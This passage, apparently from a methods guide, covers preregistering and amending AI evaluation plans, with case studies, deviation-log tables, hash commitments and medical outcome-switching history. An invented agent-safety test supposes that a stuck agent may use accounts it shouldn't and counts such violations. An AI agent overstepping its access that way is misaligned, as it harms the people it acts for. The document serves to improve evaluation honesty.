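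Validity concerns whether the result measures what the claim is about. If the judge's marking script skips the last ten minutes of every run, repairing it makes the result more valid at any stage. Lakens therefore doesn't treat every deviation as a fault. He discusses five situations in which researchers may need to deviate, and each has an equivalent in AI evaluation:

- an unforeseen event, such as a provider withdrawing the model
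- an error in the plan, such as a threshold of 0.8% where the evaluators meant 8%
- missing information, such as a plan with no rule for refusals
- an assumption that turns out to be false, such as treating 200 scenarios as independent when they are variations on 20 plots
- the failure of something the test relies on, such as a judge that can't recognise violations

A single change can improve validity and reduce severity. An evaluator who replaces an unreliable judge after seeing the headline result may well get a more accurate count, but could also have tried three judges and kept the one that gave the most convenient result. Readers can often assess the gain in validity from the change itself, but they can assess the loss of severity only if the evaluators report what they had seen and what else they had tried.

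### Reasons that hold up

The best reasons for a change are ones that people can check without knowing the scores.

Singh fixed a bug of this kind. Part of the project compared compressed models (smaller, cheaper versions of a language model) with their originals, using public records of which questions each model answered correctly. The protocol required an independent check before anyone quoted the results. Singh recomputed ten of the comparisons with new code written from the protocol, and all 262 values matched. But Singh also found that many comparisons were missing. The original code skipped a comparison when the newest pair of runs didn't match, instead of trying earlier runs as the protocol required, and it couldn't read a newer file format.

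The repair increased the number of comparisons from 1,254 to 1,807. Among models compressed by the online community, the share with a detectable difference from the original rose from 17.5% to 26.5%. Singh states that the repair was made after the results were known, but this reduces the study's severity only slightly, because the frozen protocol had already specified which comparisons to include. Requiring the check in advance also helped, because people search harder for bugs when they dislike a result.

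Lu and Yan excluded two toxicity datasets because the task was broken. The loading code trained detectors on active molecules as normal examples, but the test counted active molecules as anomalies. Anyone can confirm this by reading the code and the data files.

Evaluators who find a broken task should check all the other tasks for the same fault. Suppose they review the invented agent's six violations and find that two of the scenarios were impossible to complete without overstepping. Dropping those two lowers the rate to 4 of 198, or 2.0%. Unless the evaluators also inspect the other 194 scenarios, they will have corrected only the errors that counted against the agent.

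Evaluators have good reason to stop a test if the agent's underlying model is withdrawn, but not to finish the test with a substitute. If the supplier withdraws the model after 130 of 200 scenarios, running the last 70 on its successor would produce a combined rate that describes neither the old agent nor the new one. The 130 completed runs still describe the old agent, provided the evaluators ran the scenarios in random order. To test the new agent, they need to run all 200 scenarios on it.

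Evaluators can anticipate some of these events in the plan. In another experiment, Singh asked whether changing the sample of text used during compression could reverse the ranking of two compression methods. The main test needed eight combinations of model and benchmark, but the first stage covered only four. Singh wrote in advance that if the other four were never completed, the question would remain undecided and nobody would devise a new rule for four. All eight were completed, and the ranking reversed in five, more than the required three.

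### What to write down

In *Best Laid Plans*, a 2024 guide for psychologists, Emily Willroth and Olivia Atherton recommend reporting deviations in a standard table. Researchers quote the plan's original wording and describe what they did instead. They also give the type of deviation, the reason for it, when it happened in relation to the data, and how it might affect a reader's interpretation. AI evaluators who have kept the transcripts can often calculate the effect by applying both the old and the new rule to them.

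An entry in an AI evaluation's log should therefore have these fields:

- its number and date, with the time of day if runs were in progress
- the old text, quoted in full, and the new text
- the reason
- the results that people had seen, and who had seen them
- the results that the change affects
- the headline under both the old rule and the new one

The amendment should name who had seen the results, because people in a team know different things. An engineer who had seen only error codes can propose a new retry rule without being influenced by the scores, while a colleague who had read all the scores can't rule out that influence.

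Suppose that 12 of the 200 headline runs in the invented example timed out, and the judge found no violation in any of them. The evaluators notice this after seeing the headline result of 3.0%. They could write the following entry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | Amendment 1 to plan version 1.0 |
| Date | 14 May, 16:20 |
| Old text | "At the time limit, the judge scores what the agent has done." |
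| New text | The old sentence stays. After it: "The report also gives the rate with timed-out runs excluded and with timed-out runs counted as violations." |
| Reason | 12 runs reached the 60-minute limit while the agent was still working. The plan did not anticipate so many. |
| Results seen | All 200 headline scores, by both evaluators. Nobody had yet started the diagnostic or exploratory runs. |
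| Results affected | The headline, and the run with safeguards off, which has the same time limit |
| Headline, timeouts counted as safe (planned rule) | 6 of 200, 3.0% (95% interval 1.4% to 6.4%) |
| Headline, timeouts excluded | 6 of 188, 3.2% (1.5% to 6.8%) |
| Headline, timeouts counted as violations | 18 of 200, 9.0% (5.8% to 13.8%) |
| Decision | The planned rule still gives the headline. |

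The agent meets the release rule if the evaluators count timeouts as safe or exclude them, and fails if they count timeouts as violations. The 9.0% is a worst case, since it assumes that all 12 runs would have ended in a violation. Three violations among the 12 would be enough for the agent to fail, because they would bring the total to nine.

If the 12 timed-out runs resembled the other 188, the chance of three or more violations among them would be about 0.6%. But they may well differ, because an agent that has been stuck for an hour has more reason to try an account it shouldn't use. The evaluators could resume the 12 runs from where they stopped, or repeat them with a longer time limit, and report the outcome as a diagnostic variant.

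Whether 3.0% is also the most useful figure depends on the product. If customers' agents also stop after 60 minutes, acts that would have come later never happen. If customers can let the agent run all night, the planned rule probably understates the risk, and the company should wait for the longer runs before deciding.

### An endpoint changed between two halves

It is often harder to tell whether a real amendment improved the plan. *From Mutation to Medication* (Ashrafi and Daneshjou, 2026) tested whether language models recommend a cancer drug when the tumour has a mutation that makes it resistant to that drug. Each model chose from "strongly recommend", "consider", "insufficient evidence" and "do not recommend". The plan, written on 31 August 2026 before any model had run on these cases, counted both "strongly recommend" and "consider" as errors. It also split the genes into an exploratory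 half and a confirmatory half.

Ashrafi and Daneshjou analysed the exploratory half and amended the plan the same day, before using the confirmatory half. Under the amended plan, only "strongly recommend" counts as an error in the main test, because a doctor may have legitimate reasons to consider such a drug. They kept the original endpoint as a secondary one.

The new endpoint is more valid if one accepts the clinical argument. The test loses little severity, because a choice made on one set of genes can't take advantage of chance results in another. But both halves used the same models and prompts, so Ashrafi and Daneshjou already had some idea of how each endpoint would behave. They acknowledge that the amendment is protected against the confirmatory result but not against the exploratory half.

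The main test compares a model's recommendations for resistant and sensitive tumours within the same gene-drug pair. The p-values in the confirmatory half come from this test.

| Model | New endpoint ("strongly recommend") | Original endpoint (includes "consider") |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.042 | 0.001 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.061 | 0.332 |
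| MedGemma 4B | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.114 |
| o4-mini | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.250 | 0.010 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.366 | 0.289 |

Five of the nine models show a significant difference under the original endpoint and three under the new one, so the amendment weakened the main result. Ashrafi and Daneshjou did not correct for testing nine models. With Holm's correction, three differences would remain significant under the original endpoint and none under the new one. A researcher who wanted a striking headline would have had good reason to keep the original plan. Because the paper reports both endpoints, a reader who disagrees about "consider" can use the results for the other endpoint.

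One paper introduced another measure after the confirmatory results were known. The raw error rate has a serious weakness, because it doesn't show whether a model can tell resistant cases from sensitive ones. Qwen 2.5 7B recommended or considered the drug in 81.4% of resistant cases but also in 82.3% of sensitive ones, so it may have been agreeing with whatever the question proposed. The new measure is the difference between these two rates among cases that share a gene and a strength of evidence. Six of the nine models did measurably better than chance on it.

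This measure answers a better question than the raw rate, and they could have put it in the original plan. They chose it after the planned test had given weak results, so they label it exploratory in both the abstract and the body. On the confirmatory half alone, it separates three of those six models from zero, but that result is still exploratory because they had already analysed that half when they chose the measure. Their name for it, "primary exploratory estimand", is unfortunate because a hurried reader may remember only "primary".

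The release includes the raw outputs and both timestamped versions of the plan. Readers can therefore see what the main test was on the morning of 31 August, what it was changed to later that day, and what result each version would have given.

### One sentence with two readings

Evaluators can also change a result without changing a word of the plan, by reading it differently. This happened in the main part of Singh's project, an audit of published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. Singh asked whether each claim rested on enough test questions. The number required depends on the margin, which is the largest difference in accuracy that would still count as "as well as":

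n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²,

where m is the margin and d is the share of questions that only one of the two models answers correctly. The constants correspond to a 5% chance of wrongly declaring two models equivalent and an 80% chance of confirming that two equally accurate models are. If d is 4.8%, a margin of two percentage points requires 742 questions.

The frozen plan set the margin at two points "(and at the claim's own margin when it states one)". On the first pass, Singh used only the two-point margin and found that one of 12 claims rested on too few questions. Singh then reread the phrase in parentheses and took the largest difference each source reported between its two models as that source's own margin.

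This made the test far harsher, because n grows with the inverse square of m. A source that reported a difference of 0.15 points would now need about 132,000 questions instead of 742. The number of inadequate claims rose from one to five, then fell to four after a separate ruling that one claim used an unsuitable metric. The published figure remained four for ten days.

Amendment 2, dated 31 July 2026, withdrew this reading. The phrase in brackets never applied, because none of the sources had stated a margin. A margin is a tolerance set beforehand, so a measured difference does not count as one. With two points again used for every claim, one of the 11 was inadequate, the same one as on the first pass.

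The headline had therefore quadrupled and shrunk back without any new data. Singh had adopted the wrong reading, which produced the more striking audit, when the less striking count already existed. Freezing the plan didn't prevent this, but it made the mistake easy to demonstrate, since anyone could check whether the sources stated a margin. If Singh had kept only a summary of the plan, or had later edited the phrase to match the analysis, the dispute would have been about the plan's intended meaning.

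Each of Singh's frozen files ends with a section for dated amendments, which also state whether anyone had inspected results before the decision. The released data include every reading of the margin, and the superseded version stays online. A reader can reconstruct all four counts and their order from these records. The audit had also reported that inadequate claims needed 2.0 to 12.9 times as many questions as they had used, but Singh withdrew that range without replacing it.

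Evaluators could catch many ambiguous phrases by applying the plan to two or three invented cases before freezing it. With a made-up claim that had a reported difference but no stated margin, they would have had to decide how to read the phrase in brackets before they had a count they might want to protect.

### Quality gates that failed

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) amended a plan before any model had seen a test question, but the change still damaged the study. They tested whether a language model that checks answers would notice when an answer cites a rule that a newer one has replaced. One of their two studies used Indian regulations on rooftop solar panels, with an answer key drafted by AI.

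The researchers' plan contained two quality gates. People had to judge at least 95% of a sample of supposedly correct answers to be correct, and the automatic scorer had to agree with a human marker on at least 95% of replies. People judged 57% of the sampled answers (23 of 40) to be correct, and the scorer agreed with the marker on 70% of replies (35 of 50). Failing the first gate should have stopped the researchers from finalising the test set. Instead, they amended the plan to report both figures and carried on.

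They also relaxed the rule for keeping cases. The human readers reached a different outcome from the key in 18 of the 60 cases. In another 36, they agreed with the key on the outcome but relied on different clauses of the regulations. The original rule would have dropped both groups, leaving six cases. The new rule dropped only the 18, leaving 42 in the final test set.

The timing of these changes is acceptable because no model's test results could have influenced them, but the changes leave the validity of the results in doubt. The researchers had set the gates because results based on a faulty answer key may be meaningless, and removing a gate doesn't fix the key. If evaluators think they may want to continue after failing a gate, they should specify in the plan what they will do then, such as reporting the study as descriptive only.

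Shah and colleagues eventually did that, moving the solar study to an appendix and basing none of their main results on it. They also calculated its results under the different rules. In the table, a negative number means that a model with access to a register of replaced rules was worse at telling good answers from bad ones than a simple lookup in the same register.

| Cases used | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
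|---|---|---|
| All 42, under the amended rule | −45 points | −11 points |
| Without cases whose sample answers people had found flawed | −47 points | −12 points |
| Six, under the original rule | −50 points | +17 points |

The Holm-adjusted p-value for Gemma is 0.043 in the first row and 0.083 in the second. For Qwen, even the direction of the result depends on the rule, and six cases are too few to show which direction is right.

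The plan also specified the sentence to use for each possible result. For Gemma's result, the sentence said that adding the model to a correct register made checking worse than using the register alone. Shah and colleagues printed it and then argued against reading it literally. A register lookup can only produce the objection that a rule is out of date, but Gemma also raised other objections, some of them perhaps justified, and the plan counted these as false alarms. If only objections about a rule's validity count, the gap shrinks from 45 points to 6. Shah and colleagues label this second calculation an afterthought and keep the planned result, which is a good way to handle a scoring rule that turns out to be unfair.

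Readers can reconstruct nearly everything about the changes made before the test, because the release includes the plan, its amendments and a list of when the researchers recorded them. Later changes, which include a move to different computers, a server crash and two extra models, are harder to check. The paper summarises them, but the dated entries are in an internal log that the researchers haven't released. The paper also discloses that not all the co-authors signed the second amendment, though the lead author approved it and stated that they agreed.

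Shah and colleagues changed the plan for their main study when they already had results for three of the four models. The study used 48 internet standards that newer standards had replaced. They deleted a random half of the replacements from the register and tested whether the models would still notice the outdated citations by reading the documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations affected by the deletions when it worked without the register, but only one when it had the register. The change to the plan was to add a second random choice of deletions, because a pilot had shown that the choice could matter.

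Adding data after seeing the results is risky if researchers stop once they like the answer. Shah and colleagues kept the first set of deletions as the planned test and fixed the analysis of the second before running it. Gemini caught 22 of 24 without the register and 4 of 24 with it. The two sets share 12 replacements, so only the other 12 provide new evidence. Shah and colleagues therefore call the second set a robustness check, not a replication.

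They handled an outright mistake equally well. Their first analysis had reused some replies from the pilot, most of them collected with slightly different software settings. When they requested all of those replies again, the scores changed on 0 to 12 of each model's 1,152 items, and no conclusion changed. Reporting the number of changed scores is much more useful than just saying the effect was small.

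### Public measures that change after release

Organisations that maintain benchmarks and indices also revise them, often after people have quoted the old figures for months. METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, publishes a "time horizon" for each model. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's table of January 2026 gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. In March, METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, with a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would bring 320 minutes down to 256.

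The models hadn't changed, but anyone who compares one model's January figure with another's April figure could mistake the correction for a difference in ability. A trend line that mixes the two versions would show progress slowing when only the calculation had changed. A version number next to each value prevents both errors, as long as the old table remains available.

A revision can also change which model comes first. In the March 2026 version of ARC Prize's paper on ARC-AGI-3, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.37%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the April revision, it was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The broad conclusion is the same, because people can solve all of the games and both scores are close to zero, but the revision matters for any claim about which company was ahead. To understand the change, readers need both models' scores in both versions and a description of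 what ARC Prize altered.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, made a larger correction to FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. The second version, from June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems instead of 50, so each is worth 2.3 percentage points instead of 2.0. A model's percentage on that tier could therefore change even if it solved the same problems.

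How well old and new scores can be compared depends on what was wrong with the problems. If a problem's official answer was incorrect, Epoch can regrade a model's saved answers. If the question was faulty, the model has to attempt the corrected version, which may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model. With a log that lists each problem as removed, reworded or given a new answer, readers could tell which old scores are still comparable with new ones.

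## How can an outsider check that the plan came before the results?

A record of changes to a plan is only as trustworthy as its dates, which researchers often supply themselves. A sceptical reader wants to know that the plan existed on the stated date, that nobody had already run the test, and that there were no other, undisclosed plans. Most evidence about timing addresses only the first of these.

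### What each kind of record proves

| Record | What an outsider can verify | How an evaluator could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Dated file | Almost nothing | Change the date |
| Commit in a version-control system | The order of the saved versions | Rebuild the history with false dates |
| Push to a public host | That the text was public by the time somebody else copied it | Replace or delete it later |
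| Registry entry | The text, and the date the registry received it | Run the test first, or register several plans |
| Published hash | That this exact text existed when the hash appeared | Run the test first, or publish several hashes |
| Copy held by a third party | The text and the date of receipt, if the reader trusts the holder | Run the test first, or use several holders |

Git, the most widely used version-control system, saves snapshots of a project called commits. It computes each commit's identifier from the files, the dates and the previous commit's identifier, so nobody can alter an old plan without changing every later identifier. But Git takes the dates from the user's computer, and users can enter different ones. An evaluator could write a plan on Friday, date it Monday and rebuild the rest of the history on top of it in a few minutes. An outsider would notice only if they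 had kept one of the old identifiers.

Pushing the commit to a public host such as GitHub helps because another company then receives a copy. However, the host's web page normally shows the date written in the commit, not the date the host received it. Evaluators who rely on a push should ask a web archive to save the page the same day.

A registry such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework (OSF) dates each plan itself and keeps the text as submitted. PREP-Eval's first registration step uses this kind of repository.

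### Three papers and their dates

In *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, Chaudhary (2026) studied how to make existing language models process Nepali with fewer tokens. The paper lists nine commits to the plan over three days. Chaudhary committed the first version at 17:59 on 4 October 2026, then found that other researchers had published its main ideas five weeks earlier, and committed a new plan at 18:16.

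According to the commit times, this second plan came before any training. Chaudhary calls it the "retrofit registration" because the method retrofits a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) to a finished model, not because the plan was written after the results. Chaudhary had already measured how far the text would shrink, which was the subject of one of the plan's four hypotheses, and so reports that result as a measurement and not as a successful prediction.

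All nine commits are in a repository that Chaudhary controls, and the paper acknowledges that they document the plan "without an external timestamp". The plan's content is some evidence that it came before the results, because its main hypothesis failed. The hypothesis was that the new method would predict Nepali text at most 0.01 bits per byte worse than either alternative, but the method did worse than leaving the tokenizer alone by 0.038 on one model and 0.070 on the other. Someone inventing a plan after seeing those results would hardly have chosen that hypothesis. This argument works only for predictions that failed, so readers have to take Chaudhary's word for the timing of those that succeeded.

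Posting the 18:16 commit's full identifier in a registry would have taken a minute. The seven characters printed in the paper would not be enough, because they allow only about 268 million combinations, and a computer could produce a different commit with the same seven characters by trial and error.

*The Weight of Teamwork* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a team of language-model "scientists" finds better equations for a set of data when its members read one another's messages. The results file is dated 11:53:17 on 26 July 2026. The earliest document that defines the three main comparisons is dated 12:04:47, eleven and a half minutes later, so Shi and colleagues call all three comparisons exploratory.

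The researchers could probably have changed either time without anybody noticing, so these inconvenient dates are more believable than convenient ones would have been. The label doesn't make the evidence weak. Agents that each read one neighbour's latest message scored 0.33 lower, on a logarithmic scale of accuracy, than agents working independently (95% interval 0.18 to 0.49 lower). The corrected p-value was about 0.0000006. It would still be below 0.001 if multiplied by 1,000 to allow for a thousand other comparisons the researchers might have picked.

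Bei, Arbuzov and colleagues (2026) say in *Context Compression Is Not One Thing* that they filed a plan before collecting data. They left out the plan's identifier and filing date to keep the paper anonymous for reviewers, and promise to restore both in the final version. Until then, reviewers can't check the claim unless an editor does it for them.

Restoring the date will not show when the plan was amended. The registered main hypothesis was that rewriting documents in a terse symbolic format helps more when a question needs more steps of reasoning, but the results did not support it. The central finding is instead that the format beat three crude ways of shortening the text by 14 to 20 points. The researchers added that comparison through an amendment in their own repository, which they say they filed before the relevant runs. The evidence for its timing is therefore their own log, not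 the registry. Researchers who register a plan should also register its amendments.

### How a hash commitment works

Evaluators who don't want to publish a plan yet can publish its hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length code. With SHA-256, a common choice, the code has 64 characters.

1. The evaluators finish the plan and add a long random string at the end.
2. They run the file through SHA-256 and get the 64 characters.
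3. They publish those characters somewhere that sets its own date, such as a registry.
4. They run the test.
5. They release the original file, including the random string.
6. Any reader can run the file through SHA-256 and compare the result with the published code.

Changing a single comma in the plan produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different file with the same code. The random string in the file, which readers don't know, prevents them from guessing the plan. Without it, readers who knew everything in the plan except the release threshold could try 1%, 2%, 3% and so on until one version's code matched.

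A matching hash shows that the plan existed when the hash was published, but it doesn't show that nobody had already run the test. The evaluators of the invented agent could run all 200 scenarios on Monday, see the results and write a plan to suit them on Tuesday, publish its hash on Wednesday and announce the start of testing on Thursday. A registry entry has the same weakness. Researchers state on AsPredicted's form whether they have collected the data yet, but the entry doesn't prove that their answer is true.

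Hashes can also show whether files have changed since the hashes were recorded. Shi and colleagues checked 1,341 files from their original run against a stored list and found no mismatches. This kind of check can detect later edits to the results, but it can't show what anybody had planned before producing them. It also can't recover the exact version of the program that ran their July experiments, which nobody saved.

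### Eight plans, one of them revealed

Suppose the evaluators of the invented agent can't decide which of two judges to use, whether to include timed-out runs, and whether to include refusals. With two options for each choice, there are eight possible plans. They write all eight, publish a hash of each in a different place, and run the 200 scenarios once. Then they calculate the result under every plan and reveal only a plan under which the agent passes.

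The revealed plan matches its hash and predates the first run, but the evaluators still chose the headline after seeing the results.

They could also run a separate test for each plan. An agent with a true violation rate of 8% passes the company's release test 1.8% of the time. With eight independent tests, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.982⁸, or about 14%. Eight readings of the same transcripts usually agree more closely than eight separate tests would, but one lenient judge may be enough to produce a pass.

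If someone registers eight plans and reports only one, the simplest remedy is a registry that lists every plan, because readers can then ask what happened to the other seven. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) points to two existing safeguards: AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, and OSF requires plans to become public after an embargo. Neither would obviously catch someone who spread eight plans over several registries, and the paper suggests a public registry of all preregistered analyses that use language models. For hashed plans, a sensible rule would be that evaluators post every hash on one public list and eventually reveal the plan behind each one. Readers could treat a hash whose plan is never revealed as an unfavourable result.

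Access logs can help show whether somebody ran the test before writing the plan. When evaluators use a model over the internet, its provider can record when each account sent each request, and could confirm that the first test scenario arrived after the plan was written. The log is less useful when a company tests its own model, because the company also keeps the log. If evaluators download a model and run it themselves, there is no outside log of their tests.

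A better arrangement is for an independent evaluator to hold the test scenarios and run them only after the company has agreed to one plan. The company can't have tried out the scenarios beforehand because it never had them, and the evaluator would know if it submitted more than one plan. The company could still have practised on similar scenarios of its own.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

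Thomas and colleagues propose another way to rule out earlier runs, by using a model that nobody outside its developer can have used when the plan is registered. They are concerned about researchers who use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to classify texts, and adjust the prompt until the result is significant (p-hacking). Under their protocol, researchers perfect the procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then run the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

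The rule for choosing models has to be exact enough for a stranger to apply it to any new release. It can name model families and set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. The plan should also state when researchers may reject a model, such as when more than half of its answers are unusable, and how they will handle a new model family.

They tested the idea on two questions with known answers, using 20 models from four providers and 11 configurations (combinations of prompt and settings). One question was what share of 100 peer reviews from 2020 a machine had written. The true share is presumably zero, because the reviews predate widely available language models. The other was how often the second of two consecutive food diaries listed fewer calories than the first. The true answer is about half the time. A configuration counted as a successful hack if it pushed the answer at least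 three percentage points above the true value.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks, out of all usable results | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| Hacks that also worked on the next model | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| Hacks that the protocol would have blocked | 17 of 23 (74%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |
| 95% interval for the share blocked | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |

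The first row matters for interpreting the others. With the food diaries, a configuration that had worked on one model worked on the next 27% of the time, compared with 24% for configurations in general, so the search had gained the researcher almost nothing, which is the aim of the protocol. With the peer reviews, the figures were 26% and 12%, so the researcher kept part of the advantage from searching.

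A 27% chance of a false finding is still high, but it comes largely from the lenient threshold. If someone judged the 100 pairs of diaries by tossing a coin, the second day would win at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. Thomas and colleagues chose 53% to detect small shifts, and they note that a conventional 5% significance test would require 59%. Only two of the 184 diary results reach 59%. Because the hacks were mostly small, some would probably have vanished with fresh diaries even on the old model. Testing that would show how much of the protection comes from changing the model.

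They also followed their own protocol. They registered the plan on AsPredicted on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out on 31 March. Of the seven configurations that had worked on the preceding model, GPT 5.4, six (86%) failed on Grok, though with so few cases the 95% Wilson interval runs from 49% to 97%. GPT 5.4 was too recent to be among the pilot models named in the plan. But all five configurations that had worked on GPT 5.3, released two days before GPT 5.4, also failed on Grok, so using GPT 5.4 didn't inflate the failure rate.

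The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks when the simulated researcher chose the configuration most likely to carry over. It blocked at least half when the eligible models came from a single provider, though some of those samples were very small. To check that the protocol doesn't also suppress real findings, Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create true differences. The next model detected these differences about as often as a repeat measurement with the same model did.

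Waiting for a newer model wouldn't give the same protection, because the researcher could search for a new hack once the model was released. Four of the six models released after the registration could be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations. During the period studied, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of only about ten days for the next eligible model.

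Both tests used questions with two possible answers and only 100 items each, so they don't show how well the protocol works for long written answers or for agents. The protocol also can't replace an ordinary plan when the question is about a particular product. A company deciding whether to release version 2.3 of its agent learns little from a test of version 2.4, because that test measures a different system's performance. The company could still use the protocol for the judge by naming the next eligible language model as the scorer. A developer can run its own next model before the public can, so an outsider should be wary if the people registering the plan had early access.

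### Plans that have to stay private

Some plans shouldn't be published before the test, and parts of them perhaps never should be. A plan for testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon may list the tasks that an attacker would need to solve. Even harmless tasks lose their value as a test if the developer can train on them.

Evaluators can lodge such a plan privately with an independent body, publish its hash and disclose the text later. If they remove dangerous passages before releasing the plan, the file will no longer match an ordinary hash. They can avoid this by hashing each part separately, with its own random string, and publishing all the hashes together. For the invented agent, the parts might be the metric, the release threshold, the scoring rules, the scenarios and the prompts. After the test, the evaluators could release the first three, and readers could verify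 them without seeing the scenarios. The independent body would check the rest and confirm that the scenarios used were the ones in the plan.

To check that the plan came first, an outsider needs access to more than the plan. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third parties verify leading AI developers' safety and security claims, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". An auditor with that access could hold the private plan and compare it with the company's run logs, including any runs from before the plan's date.

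*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers can currently substantially influence the scope, timing and publication of assessments that use non-public information. If a company can decide after the test whether to publish the assessment, it can suppress a bad result however well the auditor has documented the plan. The auditor should therefore get the company's agreement, before the first run, to publish at least the headline result and the date of the plan.

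## Does fixing the plan in advance work?

A written plan might stop researchers from choosing a convenient result, and it lets other people notice if they did. The evidence for the second benefit is much stronger. Most of it comes from medicine and psychology, where outsiders have compared hundreds of plans with the papers that followed. In AI, two detailed deviation records from 2026 show how analyses differed from their plans, but neither can show what the researchers would have reported without a plan.

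### Plans and papers in medicine

*Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (An-Wen Chan and colleagues, 2004) compared the protocols of 102 Danish trials with their published articles. Ethics committees had approved the protocols in 1994 and 1995 and kept copies, so the trial researchers couldn't have rewritten them later. In 62% of trials, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. They were also more likely to report an outcome fully if it was statistically significant. When Chan's team asked them about unreported outcomes, 86% of those who replied denied having any, despite evidence to the contrary.

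Researchers may have good reasons to change an outcome, so a mismatch between the planned and reported outcomes doesn't by itself reveal a motive. But changes made for good reasons should not favour significant results.

Since 2005, many leading medical journals have required researchers to register trials in advance. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2009), Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues examined 323 trials published in 2008. Only 147 had a clear primary outcome registered before the trial ended. In 46 of these (31%), the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. Mathieu's team could determine the direction of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant result.

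The two studies cover different trials from different decades, and the 31% leaves out the majority of trials, whose researchers had not registered them properly. We therefore can't conclude from the 62% and 31% figures that registration halved the problem. A 2015 systematic review by Jones and colleagues also found changed primary outcomes in nearly one in three studies.

A trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers shows how much harm adding outcomes after an analysis can do. The protocol named two primary and six secondary outcomes, and the drug did no better than a placebo on any of the eight. After a first analysis, the researchers introduced 19 new outcomes, of which four favoured the drug. The manufacturer then used the trial to market paroxetine for children and teenagers for years. The protocol existed throughout, but it did not help until someone compared it with the published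 article.

The COMPare project, led by the British doctor Ben Goldacre, made such comparisons as soon as trials were published. His team checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found undeclared discrepancies in 58. The team wrote to the journals about each of the 58. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five published none. The team reported that editors and trial researchers were typically dismissive, misdescribed the reporting standards and sometimes attacked the team personally.

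COMPare's figures show that a public plan is a weak constraint if the people who could enforce it don't want to, since some of these journals formally required researchers to explain departures from the protocol. COMPare counted any undeclared change, including changes to minor outcomes, so the 58 trials did not necessarily reach the wrong conclusion.

### The PACE trial

It can be hard to tell whether researchers switched an outcome or improved it. PACE, a British trial, assigned 641 patients with chronic fatigue syndrome to one of four treatments. In 2011 the investigators reported that cognitive behavioural therapy and graded exercise therapy were moderately effective. But after collecting the initial data, they had changed how they scored the two main measures, which were patients' own ratings of their fatigue and physical functioning.

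With the new scoring, about 60% of patients in each of the two therapy groups improved. The original protocol gives about 20%, and critics who reanalysed the data found no significant difference in improvement rates between the treatments.

The investigators had also relaxed their definition of recovery. They lowered the required score for physical functioning from 85 to 60, although some patients had scored above 60 when they were ill enough to join the trial. Under the new definition, 22% of patients given either therapy recovered, compared with 7% of those given only specialist medical care. Under the original definition, recovery rates were much lower and again did not differ significantly between groups.

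The investigators replied that the new scoring better captured differences between patients, and that two independent oversight committees had approved it. They pointed out that nobody counted as recovered at the start, because recovery also required patients to rate their health as much better and no longer meet the definition of the illness. They defended self-ratings by arguing that patients are the best judges of their own health. In 2019 the UK's Health Research Authority found no regulatory concerns and praised the trial's transparency, though it considered some of the criticisms outside its remit.

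The committees' approval is some evidence against deliberate manipulation. It doesn't show whether 60 was a sensible threshold for recovery, and because the trial was not blinded, the people running it could have had a sense of how patients were doing. The reanalysis still found a small improvement on one of the two original measures after a year, but the improvement had disappeared by the long-term follow-up. Much of the dispute is therefore about how large the effect was and how long it lasted, which a single table comparing the old and new scoring would have made clear in 2011. Instead, outsiders had to obtain the data through a freedom of information case, and their full reanalysis appeared in 2018.

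### Fewer positive results

If fixing the plan stops researchers from picking the outcome that worked, positive results should become rarer. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked for this in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. The US trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before that year, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later.

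A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and neither industry sponsorship nor a change in the use of placebos explained it. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from other changes around the same time. For instance, ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left new drugs less room to help. Researchers may also have tested the most promising drugs first.

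In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel and colleagues avoided the problem of timing by comparing two kinds of psychology paper from the same period. A journal provisionally accepts a Registered Report on the basis of its plan, before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of 71 Registered Reports and 96% of 152 ordinary papers.

The 96% is hard to believe as a success rate for honest tests. Suppose half of the hypotheses that psychologists test are true, and that a typical study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The expected share of positive results is then 42.5% (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5%). Even if every hypothesis were true, the expected share would be only 80%.

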